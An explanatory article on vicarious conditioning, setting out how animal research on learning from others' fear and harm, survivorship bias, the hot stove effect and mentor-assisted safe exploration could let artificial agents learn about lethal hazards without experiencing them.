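# Vicarious conditioning: how artificial agents can learn about hazards from others' experience

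## Trial and error, and what watching others could replace

Vicarious conditioning is learning to fear or value something because of what happened to another individual. Young monkeys that see an older monkey panic at a snake avoid snakes afterwards, though no snake has ever bitten them. Psychologists have studied this process for decades. AI researchers have taken it up more recently, because training an agent by reward usually depends on trial and error, and an agent that learns about dangers by trying them may not survive. The individual that watches is called the observer, and the one it watches is called the demonstrator, even if it doesn't intend to teach anything.

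### How a reinforcement learner learns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions by scoring what follows from them. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the standard terms. The agent acts in an environment, which is always in some *state*. For a delivery robot, the state is its position, speed and surroundings. Often the agent gets only a partial view of the state, called an *observation*, such as a single camera image. It picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that may be positive, negative or zero. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training changes the policy so that it collects more reward. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a *terminal state*, where the interaction stops. The agent then usually begins again from a new start.

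Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor*, written γ and usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The *return* from a state is the sum of the discounted rewards that follow it, and the *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under its current policy.

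Most of the experiments on artificial agents and hazards train the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and adjusting the policy several times based on that experience. It removes the incentive to make any action much more or less probable in one update.

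All of this is direct sampling, meaning the agent learns what a state or action leads to by entering that state or taking that action. For most of what an agent has to learn, this is only slow. But some states and actions, called hazards, damage or end the agent, so it can't learn about them this way without being harmed.

### A death with no reward attached

Consider a robot with three states: a path, a ledge beside the path, and the ground far below. From the path the robot can stay where it is or step onto the ledge. From the ledge it can step back or walk off. Hitting the ground wrecks the robot and ends the episode, and no step anywhere earns a reward. A simple learner keeps one number for each state, its estimated value, and corrects that number after every step. Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, give the standard rule:

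V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the robot has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. The learning rate α is a fraction that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the error, which is what the step turned out to be worth minus what the robot expected.

If every value starts at zero, a robot that walks off the ledge receives a reward of 0 and arrives in a state worth 0. The error is 0 + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the value of the ledge does not change, however many times the robot falls. In Murphy's definition, a terminal state leads only to itself, with zero reward, so a wrecked robot has the same return as one that stands on the path for ever. Discounting does not help either. Murphy points out that a factor of 0.99 amounts to assuming a 1 per cent chance that the interaction ends at each step,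 but that chance is the same on the path as on the ledge.

*Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) calls such an ending non-descriptive. The extrinsic reward, which comes from the environment itself, is zero at the moment of death, so nothing marks the state as bad. PPO does not keep a table of three numbers, but it fails for the same reason. It weights each adjustment by the action's *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected, and here every advantage is zero apart from the noise of an untrained network. Sanchez and colleagues trained an agent with plain PPO in Sidewalk, a simulated pavement with this kind of ending. The agent earned no reward over its last 200 training episodes. They write that the ending gave it "no gradient for learning avoidance", meaning no direction in which to adjust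 the policy. Few public test environments have such endings. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues could point to only a handful in an earlier paper, *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), which gives Sidewalk and Lavagap as examples.

The difficulty depends on the other rewards being zero too. If there is a charging station worth 1 at the end of the path, fifteen steps away, a robot that has reached it a few times will start to learn that the ledge is worse than the path, because a fall now forfeits a return of 0.86 at a discount factor of 0.99. Until it first reaches the station, though, the robot is no better off than before. Engineers often add a small penalty for every step to discourage delay, which can make matters worse. With a penalty of 0.01 a step and the same discount factor, staying on the path for ever returns −1, while walking off the ledge ends the penalties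 almost at once, so an agent that optimises well will learn to walk off.

The obvious fix is to add a penalty, say −1, for reaching the ground. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first fall lowers the value of the ledge to −0.1 and the second to −0.19. It takes 22 falls to push the value below −0.9, and more if the robot sometimes steps back safely, which moves the estimate back towards zero. The value of the path doesn't change until the second episode, when the robot steps from it onto a ledge that now has a slightly negative value. A higher learning rate speeds this up, and at a rate of 1 a single fall is enough. But the robot must fall at least once at any learning rate, because the −1 enters the calculation only when it hits the ground.

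In a simulator, those falls use up little besides computing time. In the physical world they destroy robots, and an agent with only one life would receive its correction too late to use it. Sanchez and colleagues (2025) review the existing ways around this problem and find them all inadequate. Controllers that block dangerous actions in advance need to know how the environment responds to every action. Methods that learn those responses from experience have to visit the dangerous states to do so. A policy trained elsewhere avoids the hazards that came up in its training but cannot adapt to later ones. Sanchez and colleagues were arguing for a rival method, so they had reason to emphasize these drawbacks, but it is hard to dispute the underlying point that knowledge of a hazard must come from a designer, from the agent's own accidents or from somebody else's.

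### Learning from one's own outcomes

Psychologists divide first-hand learning of this sort into two kinds. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, whatever the animal does. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, measured the saliva of dogs whose salivary duct had been surgically redirected to the outside of the cheek. Food placed in the mouth started the flow within one or two seconds without any learning, which makes food an unconditioned stimulus. A metronome's beat has no such effect on an untrained dog, but in a dog that had learned it signaled food, saliva began to flow after 9 seconds, and eleven drops fell within 45 seconds. The metronome had become a conditioned stimulus, a cue that is neutral at first and gains its effect by predicting something that matters.

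Dogs have to learn to salivate even at the sight of food, as they do at the sound of the metronome. Pavlov describes puppies that a colleague raised on milk alone for months. They did not salivate when shown bread or meat until they had eaten these foods several times.

In instrumental conditioning, an animal learns from the consequences of its own actions. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in a puzzle box, which they could escape by a series of manoeuvres to reach a piece of fish. Macmillan's *Cat in a puzzle box*, a textbook figure based on his 1898 results, shows the cats improving over successive trials. Thorndike's generalisation, the law of effect, also covers punishment. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Edward L. Thorndike*, responses with satisfying consequences become more likely to recur in the same situation, while aversive consequences weaken the association.

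The two kinds of conditioning correspond fairly closely to parts of the robot's learning. Guidi and colleagues liken the value update above to Pavlovian conditioning, because it predicts what a state leads to without ranking the actions available there. The instrumental part is choosing actions by their consequences, which a reinforcement learner does through its policy. The dog, the cat and the robot can all learn only from outcomes they experience themselves.

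### Learning from somebody else's

Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2019), in *Social learning through associative processes*, show how little has to change for that limitation to go. They model an animal that meets a stimulus S, makes a response B and then meets a second stimulus S′. Two numbers change as a result:

Δw(S) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Δv(S→B) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

The first line describes Pavlovian learning, where w(S) is the learned value of the stimulus S. The second describes instrumental learning, where v(S→B) is the learned value of responding to S with B. In both, u(S′) is the inborn value of what comes next, S′. The equations allow S′ to be a sound that another animal makes, as well as a bite or a meal.

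Their simulation of predator avoidance uses this freedom. The predator starts out neutral, and a companion's alarm call has a large negative inborn value. When a young animal ignores the predator and then hears the call, the predator acquires a negative value and the animal becomes less likely to ignore it next time. The simulated learners had an experienced companion in only half of their encounters, and the companion called only half the time, yet they learned to escape much faster than lone learners did. Lind and colleagues write that for a lone learner, "nothing can be learned unless the predator attacks". The model leaves out injury and death, so it probably understates how badly the lone learner fares. The observer's dislike of the alarm call is also built in, so the simulation shows that simple associative learning is enough once that dislike exists, but not how an agent without instincts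 would acquire it.

As a working definition, vicarious conditioning is when an observer comes to value or fear a cue, place or action because of what it saw happen to another agent in connection with it. The observer must perceive either the outcome or the demonstrator's reaction to it, without having undergone the outcome itself. Its own valuation must change and stay changed after the demonstrator has gone.

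If a second robot watches the first fall from the ledge, and its own machinery turns that sight into a −1 for the ledge, it learns to value the ledge less without being damaged. The fall still destroys one robot, but any number of others could learn from watching it. No robot needs to fall if a demonstrator's alarm at the edge is enough of a signal.

However, an agent that sees another fall does not itself receive the reward of −1. Lind and colleagues discuss this gap as the correspondence problem. An animal that watches another eat a sweet fruit does not taste the sweetness, and gets at most some visible sign of what the other tastes. An observer has to connect what it sees of another's situation with how the same situation would look and feel to itself, and it has to know that the outcome was bad. Evolution has partly solved this problem for animals, but people have to build a solution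 into machines. Sanchez and colleagues do this in their 2026 method by having the demonstrator communicate a number for how good or bad the outcome was.

Several other ways of learning from others resemble vicarious conditioning but work differently around a hazard. Suppose a robot edges along a ledge towards a charger and falls while another robot watches. Imitation, which *What's Special about Human Imitation* defines as learning and faithfully reproducing a demonstrated response, would send the watcher over the edge too, because it copies actions regardless of their outcome. Emulation, which *Emulative learning of a two-step task in free-ranging domestic pigs* (Veit, Weißhaupt and colleagues, 2023) describes as reproducing the effect of a demonstration with a different action, would teach the watcher nothing about the ledge, because a fall is not a result worth pursuing. Local enhancement,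 the tendency to go where others are, would bring the watcher to the ledge before it knew anything about the place. These three are useful when the demonstrator is doing well. Verbal instruction can warn of a danger, but the learner does not see anyone come to harm.

### Five cases

A rat watches another rat, the demonstrator, receive a shock just after a tone. The observer cannot see the current, so it perceives the outcome through the demonstrator's reaction, a jump and a squeal. The demonstrator's actions don't matter, because the shock comes whatever it does. If the tone later frightens the observer when it is alone, this is the Pavlovian form of vicarious conditioning. A rat that freezes while its neighbour squeals may be responding to the squeal and have learned nothing about the tone. *Watch and Learn* (Skversky-Blocq, Haaker and Shechner, 2021) reports that most experiments on people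 follow the watching phase with a test in which the demonstrator is absent, which guards against mistaking such a response for learning.

A child who hears from a parent that the stove burns receives only a label, with no action, outcome or reaction to go with it, so the case does not count under the definition above. Others define the term more broadly. Skversky-Blocq and colleagues class verbal instruction as vicarious learning, alongside observation, and use a toddler and a stovetop as their example. The narrower definition is useful because an engineer would have to build a system that understands warnings separately from one that draws conclusions from what it sees. In practice, instruction and observation mix, as when a parent shouts a warning and snatches the child's hand away, supplying a reaction along with the words. The review notes that many laboratory procedures for children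 also add spoken information to the demonstration, which makes it hard to tell how much the children learned from watching.

A bird that follows its flock to food observes where the others are, and perhaps that they are feeding. *The evolution of social learning mechanisms and cultural phenomena in group foragers* treats this local enhancement as something that needs no special machinery, since animals that move in groups approach places where group members already are. Once there, the bird eats and learns from its own meal, so this is not vicarious conditioning. The bird would follow the flock to poisoned grain in the same way. If it had instead stayed on its branch, watched the others sicken and avoided the grain from then on, that would have been vicarious conditioning. Learning from experience and learning from watching can be hard to separate. In the model by Lind and colleagues, a gull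 that joins others at a food truck learns partly from the chips it eats and partly from seeing the others handle the paper bags.

The hardest case is an agent that finds a wrecked robot beside a ledge, because it sees only the outcome, without any action or reaction. This counts as vicarious conditioning if the agent gives the ledge a lower value because of the wreck, but it is a weak instance. The agent cannot tell whether the robot fell, broke down or was dumped there. If it already treats wrecks as bad, it may learn to stay away from the ledge, but it cannot learn which movement to avoid there.

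Training a classifier on images labelled dangerous is not vicarious conditioning, because the classifier has no demonstrator whose fate it could observe and takes no actions that a changed valuation could alter. The memory in the 2026 method of Sanchez and colleagues is also a classifier, trained on short recorded sequences that are each labelled with a good or bad outcome. But those labels record how a demonstrator's run turned out, and the classifier's output becomes an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates itself and adds to the reward from the environment. If an engineer wrote the labels without drawing on any demonstrator's experience, the agent would still learn to avoid the ledge, but it would be learning from the engineer.

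## How much an observed outcome is worth

For a watching robot to learn about a ledge without falling off it, another robot's fall has to supply what its own fall would have supplied. The argument that it can do so has four premises:

1. The observer can see what happened to the demonstrator.
2. The observer can tell what caused it.
3. The same hazard would affect the observer.
4. The outcomes that the observer sees are a fair sample of those that occur.

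If all four were true, an agent would learn nothing from sampling directly that it couldn't learn from watching. In practice each is only partly true, and an observed outcome is worth less wherever one fails.

Outcomes are hardest to see when the harm is slow or hidden. A rat that eats a slow poison may die in its burrow hours later, so a rat that watched it eat saw only the meal. The demonstrator's reaction can help, as when one bird sees another spit out an insect, but a robot with a damaged motor shows no reaction unless an engineer has built one in. An observer that sees no harm therefore cannot be sure that none occurred. Designers can address this by having the demonstrator communicate a number for the outcome, as Sanchez and colleagues do, though a robot that is wrecked immediately may not be able to send one.

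### The price of calling a place safe

Suppose an engineer wants to be 95 per cent confident that a robot crossing a ledge has less than a 1 per cent risk of being destroyed. If the risk were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of n harmless crossings in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 299. The engineer therefore needs 299 crossings without an accident, or 2,995 to show that the risk is below 0.1 per cent. A robot that does the testing itself, on a ledge where the risk is 1 per cent, has only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving all 299 crossings.

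Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a much more general result about agents that explore alone. It covers agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever, any given event will either happen or become permanently unreachable for the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated. An agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal under the standard definition, because no policy does any better from inside the trap.

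Watching others spares the observer this risk, but somebody still has to make the 299 crossings. If the true risk is 1 per cent and testing stops at the first accident, the expected loss is 0.95 of a robot, whoever makes the crossings. The total falls only when many observers use the same record. A thousand robots would lose about 950 if each tested the ledge alone, but at most one in testing if they all relied on one set of tests. This assumes that the demonstrators cross to produce the record. If they would have crossed anyway, as foraging animals do, observing them adds no deaths.

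### What one death is worth

Showing that a place is dangerous takes far less evidence. Suppose an observer starts with a 10 per cent belief that a route kills everyone who takes it and a 90 per cent belief that it is harmless. It then sees a demonstrator take the route and die. Demonstrators sometimes die for unrelated reasons, such as a mechanical fault, and the chance of that on any one trip is 2 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the route is lethal:

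(0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.10 / 0.118 ≈ 0.85

A single death has raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.85. The size of that increase depends heavily on how rarely demonstrators die of other causes. If the chance of an unrelated death were 20 per cent, the same observation would raise the probability only to 0.36, and the observer should think that something else probably caused the death.

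Even when the route caused the outcome, the observer may not know which part of it was responsible. If a robot slips on a wet ledge while moving fast, the cause could be the ledge, the water, the speed or all of them together. An agent that samples for itself can vary one factor at a time for as long as it survives, while an observer is limited to the demonstrations it happens to see.

Then there is the question of whether the hazard would affect the observer too. Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015), in *The ecology of human fear*, give a formula from the ecologists Lima and Dill for an animal's risk of being killed by a predator:

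P(killed) = 1 − exp(−αdT)

Here α is the rate at which the animal meets predators, d is the chance that a meeting is fatal, and T is the time it spends at risk. Lima and Dill count vicarious learning among the things that can lower α. But d depends partly on the animal. If prey in a valley meet a predator once every 10 hours on average, an animal with a 10 per cent chance of dying in each meeting has a 63 per cent chance of being killed over 100 hours. A faster animal with a 1 per cent chance of dying in each meeting has less than a 10 per cent chance of being killed in that time. If the fast animal judges the valley by what happens to slow ones, it will give up a good feeding ground. A slow animal that judges the valley by what happens to fast ones makes a much more dangerous mistake, because it will underestimate its own risk of being killed.

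Suppose the observer on the lethal route thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that whatever is true of the route for the demonstrator is true for itself. If it isn't, the death carries no information and the observer falls back on its original 10 per cent. The probability that the route would kill the observer is then

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 ≈ 0.70

Further deaths on the route can make the observer certain that it kills demonstrators, but they can't raise the observer's estimate of its own risk above 0.82. For an agent with one life, that ceiling probably doesn't matter, since it should already keep away at 0.70. Doubt about whether the demonstrators' outcomes apply to the observer matters more when those outcomes are safe. One safe return proves that the route is not lethal to demonstrators, but it leaves a 2 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.10) that the route is lethal to the observer. Another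 298 safe returns would not lower that figure, so the record that satisfied the engineer above would not be enough for a robot of a different build.

People seem to apply a discount of this kind even when they have no reason to. Nicolle, Symmonds and Dolan (2011), in *Optimistic biases in observational learning of value*, had 16 people choose repeatedly among four symbols that won with probabilities of 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent. The next day they watched a replay of their own choices, shown with new symbols, and believed they were watching another participant. They therefore had the same information on both days. In tests between the two worst symbols, they picked the better one 88 per cent of the time after choosing for themselves and 58 per cent after watching. After watching, they also overestimated how often the worst symbol won. The result held in a further experiment where the symbols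 lost money instead of winning it. A control group that made its own choices on both days did better on the second, so the order of the sessions does not explain the drop.

Nicolle and colleagues suggest that observers underestimate how likely they are to suffer the bad outcomes they see others suffer, although they could not tell whether the bias is specifically social. The groups were small and played for small sums, and nobody knows whether the bias also occurs when the danger is mortal. The designer of an artificial agent can deliberately set how much it discounts observed outcomes.

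### The deaths that nobody sees

So far the observer has seen every outcome. Now suppose that ten robots enter a tunnel, five come out at the far end, and nobody sees what happened to the others. An observer at the exit has five safe crossings on record. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few trials, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The estimated chance of a safe crossing is therefore (5 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 6/7, or about 0.86. The true rate is 1/2, and the rule would have given that (6/12) if the observer had known about all ten robots. More data of the same kind increases the error. If 1,000 robots go in and 500 come out, the estimate rises to 501/502.

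This is survivorship bias, which has been much studied in business research. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, points out that people can observe only the companies that have not yet failed, and that books and the business press favour the successful ones among them. He shows that risky practices can then look profitable when they are not. Imagine 100 cautious firms that each earn 5, and 100 that gamble, of which half earn 15 and half lose 5 and close. Both groups earn 5 on average, but someone who studies only the firms still trading will find cautious ones earning 5 and gamblers earning 15.

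Denrell has had trouble persuading people of this. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), when he asked experts on "best practices" whether they had also looked at failures, they said they hadn't, "because we're interested in success!"

The bias is a particular problem for hazards because the outcome an observer most needs to see is also the one most likely to remove the demonstrator from view. Recording attempts as well as results corrects for this. An observer at the tunnel entrance that counts ten robots going in and later learns that five came out can estimate the risk correctly without seeing a robot destroyed. Many real records don't include the number of attempts. The bias can also make a hazard seem worse than it is. Wrecks stay where they fell, while robots that crossed a ledge safely leave no trace, so an observer that arrives later may overestimate the danger.

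### False alarms that last

An estimate that is too low tends to stay too low. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect and offer it as an explanation for caution that doesn't rely on a dislike of risk. Suppose half the crossings of a bridge earn 4 and the other half lose 2, for an average of 1. A robot keeps a running average of its results and crosses again only while that average is positive. If its first crossing earns 4, it comes back, and later crossings correct its overestimate. If its first crossing loses 2, it never returns and so can't find out that it was unlucky. At least half of such robots end up avoiding a bridge that is worth using.

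*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias remains even when a learner samples the apparently worse option less often instead of avoiding it altogether. Most learners that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule also end up underestimating an option's value, so calculating more accurately does not solve the problem.

Watching others can correct a false alarm, because the others keep crossing the bridge after the unlucky robot has stopped. *Hot Stove Effect*, an overview of this research, makes the same point about people, whose friends and bosses expose them to things they would otherwise have avoided. Seeing what others choose may be enough, even without seeing the outcome. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* reports three experiments on people who held a false belief that kept them from exploring. In two of them, people who could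 watch another person's choices were significantly more likely to escape the false belief. But they had trouble working out what the other person believed, and they learned little from partners who were choosing badly.

A false alarm can be corrected only if some robot still crosses the bridge. If a whole fleet learns from one record that contains a false alarm, every robot will avoid the bridge and none will produce the evidence needed to correct the record. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a "Collective Hot Stove Effect" in the valuations that groups form together. This is a drawback of sharing a record, which otherwise makes learning by observation efficient. The drawback may be acceptable where the hazard is lethal, since a false alarm only causes a detour, while a false reassurance can destroy the robot. But false alarms accumulate, and a fleet that never clears any of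 them will have fewer and fewer places to go.

### Somebody has to explore

The anthropologist Alan Rogers put the dependence on explorers into a simple model. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, starts from rats, which learn what to eat by trying things and sometimes poison themselves. A rat that copied an elder's diet would run less risk, but it could not make use of new foods. Rogers then imagines a species in which some individuals learn from the environment, at a cost, and the rest copy a random member of the previous generation. Their fitness, meaning their expected reproductive success, is

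Explorers: w + b(1 − c)

Copiers: w + b(1 − s)(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

Here w is baseline fitness, and b is what an individual gains by behaving correctly for the current environment or loses by behaving wrongly. Exploring uses up a fraction c of b, and copying uses up a fraction s. The share of copiers in the population is p, and u is the chance in any generation that the environment is disturbed, which makes old information useless.

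Rogers illustrates the model with w and b equal to 1, c = 0.9, s = 0 and u = 0.8. An explorer's fitness is then always 1.1. A lone copier among explorers does better, at 1.2, because it gets fairly recent information without the effort of exploring. If everyone copies, nobody checks the environment, and fitness falls to 1.0. Natural selection leads to a mix of five copiers to every four explorers, where both have a fitness of 1.1, the same as if nobody had ever copied.

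How much this matters for hazards depends on whether they change. If u is zero, the copiers' formula reduces to w + b(1 − s) unless the whole population copies, so copying does better whenever it loses less of the benefit than exploring does. A cliff stays where it is, so a warning about it stays useful for generations. Rogers's argument applies in full to predators, traffic and hostile websites, because they move about.

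Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, offer a way out of the paradox, in which an individual copies first and explores for itself only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. This is sensible when the risk is poor food but less useful when the hazard is lethal, because a copier with outdated information may die before it can explore for itself. Economists have found a related problem even when nothing is lethal. As *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* explains, when everyone can see the results of each other's exploration, each has a reason to wait for the others, and in theory the group explores less than it should. Experiments with people have given mixed results.

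In the best-known test of copying against exploring, Rendell and colleagues (2010) found copying more favourable than Rogers did. *Why Copy Others?* describes a computer tournament with a €10,000 prize for the best strategy, a design that researchers have since adapted for language-model agents. The simulated world offered 100 behaviours with different payoffs, which changed from time to time. In each round an agent made one of three moves. *Innovate* revealed the exact payoff of a new behaviour chosen at random. *Observe* gave a noisy report of another agent's current behaviour and its payoff. *Exploit* performed a behaviour the agent already knew and was the only move that earned anything. Agents died at random, and another agent's offspring took each dead agent's place, normally with its parent's strategy. Agents with higher average earnings were more likely to be parents.

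The organisers received 104 entries, ran them against each other in pairs, and put the ten best into a final where all competed at once. The best strategies used Observe for almost all their learning, although Innovate took no longer and was free of errors. Most theory at the time had predicted that a mixture of copying and exploring would win. The best strategies also spent little time learning, and did so mostly when payoffs had just dropped. The winner, *discountmachine*, also gave less weight to older information.

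Rendell and colleagues explain that copying succeeded because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw behaviours that others had already filtered. Rogers's copiers lacked this advantage because they copied individuals at random. Copying also benefited from the fact that each behaviour gave everyone the same reward until the environment changed. A behaviour that had rewarded a demonstrator well was therefore likely to reward the observer well too, which is not true of Denrell's gambling firms.

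However, the tournament is weak evidence about hazards, because no behaviour could hurt an agent. At worst, a bad choice earned very little, and every agent had the same 1 in 50 chance of dying in each round, whatever it did. The filter that made copying profitable also hid the bad behaviours from observers. An observer that sees only what works can stay safe by copying it, but will not know what to avoid when it has to depart from the demonstrated route.

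### Asking a mentor

An agent might do better to ask someone who already knows what to do. Several theorists have studied agents that can consult a mentor, and unlike most work on learning from others, their work includes proofs. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem to explain why some outside help is necessary. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. Nothing distinguishes them in advance, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without help.

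Cohen, Catt and Hutter responded to their pessimistic theorem with an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act in its place. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) added a safety guarantee. Its agent holds many hypotheses about how the world works. It takes the most probable ones until they cover, say, 95 per cent of its belief, and chooses the policy whose worst result under any of them is best. It tends to defer to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than that worst result. With enough pessimism, the agent will very probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers never thought to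 forbid it. The mentor might still cause one. The agent is an idealisation, since in general nobody could carry out the calculations it requires.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) wanted an algorithm that did not need such calculations. In each round, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do in that situation. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving the whole run. The aim is for that chance to approach the mentor's as the run gets longer, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

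They first prove that this is impossible in general. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where the right action in each is independent of the right action in the others. An agent that seldom asks the mentor has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a slight risk, but over a long run the risks accumulate until catastrophe is nearly certain, even though the mentor would certainly have survived.

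The aim becomes achievable if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also assume local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Their algorithm mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy, but asks the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the same action. The guarantee takes effect slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on questions over a million rounds is around 100,000 if a single number describes each situation and around 720,000 if ten numbers do. A robot's camera supplies far more than ten. The 2025 paper extends the approach to agents that must also earn a high reward, in worlds with infinitely many states, some of which the agent cannot return from.

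In the 2024 model, the agent sees the mentor's action but never any payoff. If the mentor turns left, the agent doesn't learn whether turning right would have been fatal or merely slower, but an observer that sees a robot turn right and fall does. However, the agent can ask its mentor about its current situation before anyone is harmed, whereas an observer must wait for an accident to happen where it can see it. Asking also largely avoids survivorship bias, because the agent's own uncertainty determines which cases it hears about.

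The main limitation of asking a mentor is that the mentor must already know the answer. All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent whose mentor walks off ledges may do the same. Cohen and Hutter have a related worry that a mentor who supervises and steps in may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never have taken themselves. If nobody yet knows about a hazard, no mentor can warn the agent about it, and the first knowledge of it has to come from something that happens to somebody.

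## Another animal's fear as the teaching signal

Vicarious conditioning is usually explained as Pavlovian conditioning, except that the observer learns from the fear another animal shows rather than from anything that happens to itself.

A young monkey that has never met a snake watches an older monkey that fears them. The older monkey sees a snake, backs away and grimaces, which upsets the young monkey while the snake is in plain view. After one or more such scenes, the snake alone frightens the young monkey. The older monkey's panic is the unconditioned stimulus, because it produces fear in the observer even if the observer has learned nothing about snakes. The snake becomes the conditioned stimulus.

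If this is right, a demonstrator's panic should upset an observer whether or not it can see the snake, but only an observer that can see the snake should learn to fear snakes. Mineka and Cook, the psychologists who did most of the research on monkeys, published a test of this in 1993. In the first session, every observer showed distress at the demonstrator's fear. In later sessions, only those that could see the snake still did. Mineka and Cook concluded that monkeys soon stop being upset by the sight of another monkey's fear, and that the observers who stayed afraid were probably by then afraid of the snake itself. Two other experiments in the paper also fit the account. The more fear the demonstrators showed, the more the observers showed while watching, and a single session was enough to produce a significant fear of snakes.

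An alarm with no visible cause therefore seems to be a poor teacher. It upsets the observer for a while and then stops working.

### Monkeys and snakes

This research grew out of a question about where monkeys' fear of snakes comes from. PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes* describes a 1980 experiment in which Mineka, Keir and Price compared 10 wild-reared rhesus monkeys with 10 laboratory-reared ones. Most of the wild-reared monkeys clearly feared real, toy and model snakes and were unwilling to reach past them for food, while most of the laboratory-reared monkeys reacted only mildly. The fear therefore seemed to depend on something that happens in the wild, but it seems unlikely that most wild monkeys had survived a snake attack.

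In 1984 Mineka, Davidson and colleagues tested whether monkeys could learn to fear snakes by watching other monkeys. Vaninetti (2023), in *Mineka et al. (1984) Critique*, explains that they first checked young monkeys raised in laboratory family groups and found that these had not picked up the fear from their parents. Six laboratory-reared monkeys then watched five wild-reared ones react to snakes, over six sessions of 15 trials each. The researchers then tested the observers with snakes, recording how long they took to reach for food and how fearfully they behaved. Five of the six had acquired the fear, according to the paper's abstract (Vaninetti says all six), and it was still there three months later. Six animals is a tiny sample, but the same monkeys had shown no fear of snakes beforehand, and the researchers got the same result in several later experiments.

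### Snakes but not flowers

The next question was whether a monkey would learn to fear anything that another monkey seemed to fear. This was hard to test because monkeys do not normally panic at harmless objects, so Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, used edited videotapes. They filmed two monkeys panicking at a live snake and at a very large toy one, then replaced the snake in the footage with either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. The 22 observers were laboratory monkeys that had never encountered snakes or flowers. They all saw the same panic, but it appeared to be directed at different objects. Each observer watched 144 minutes of this footage over 12 sessions.

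Before and after the sessions, each observer had to reach over actual toy snakes or flowers to get food. The researchers timed how long it took, up to 60 seconds, and counted 12 kinds of disturbed behaviour, such as grimacing, clutching the cage and staring from the back of it. Monkeys that had seen panic at snakes became significantly slower and more disturbed around the toy snakes, while those that had seen panic at flowers reached over the flowers as quickly as before.

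A second experiment, with 20 observer monkeys, used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. This time both groups saw both toys and the same amount of panic, but one group saw panic at the crocodile and the other saw panic at the rabbit. The first group learned to fear the crocodile, while the second feared neither toy. This rules out the simpler explanation that watching any panic makes monkeys nervous of reptiles.

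In an earlier experiment by Cook and Mineka, monkeys learned roughly as fast when flowers signalled a reward as when toy snakes did, so flowers are not simply harder for them to learn about. Cook and Mineka attribute the difference in fear learning to evolution, on the theory that ancestors who quickly learned to fear snakes were more likely to survive. They concede there is little direct evidence that crocodiles preyed on rhesus monkeys, and they could not say what the monkeys recognised in a motionless rubber toy of a kind they had never seen.

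If learning is this selective, watching others cannot replace direct experience for every hazard. An observer might learn nothing from a companion's terror because its ancestors never faced the hazard. Cook and Mineka point out that people often develop phobias of snakes and heights but seldom of electrical outlets, which may be at least as likely to hurt them. But the fact that small groups of monkeys showed no fear of flowers does not prove that monkeys could never learn it. Later experiments show that mice and people learn to fear plain boxes and coloured shapes by watching others, so the selectivity may not extend far beyond monkeys.

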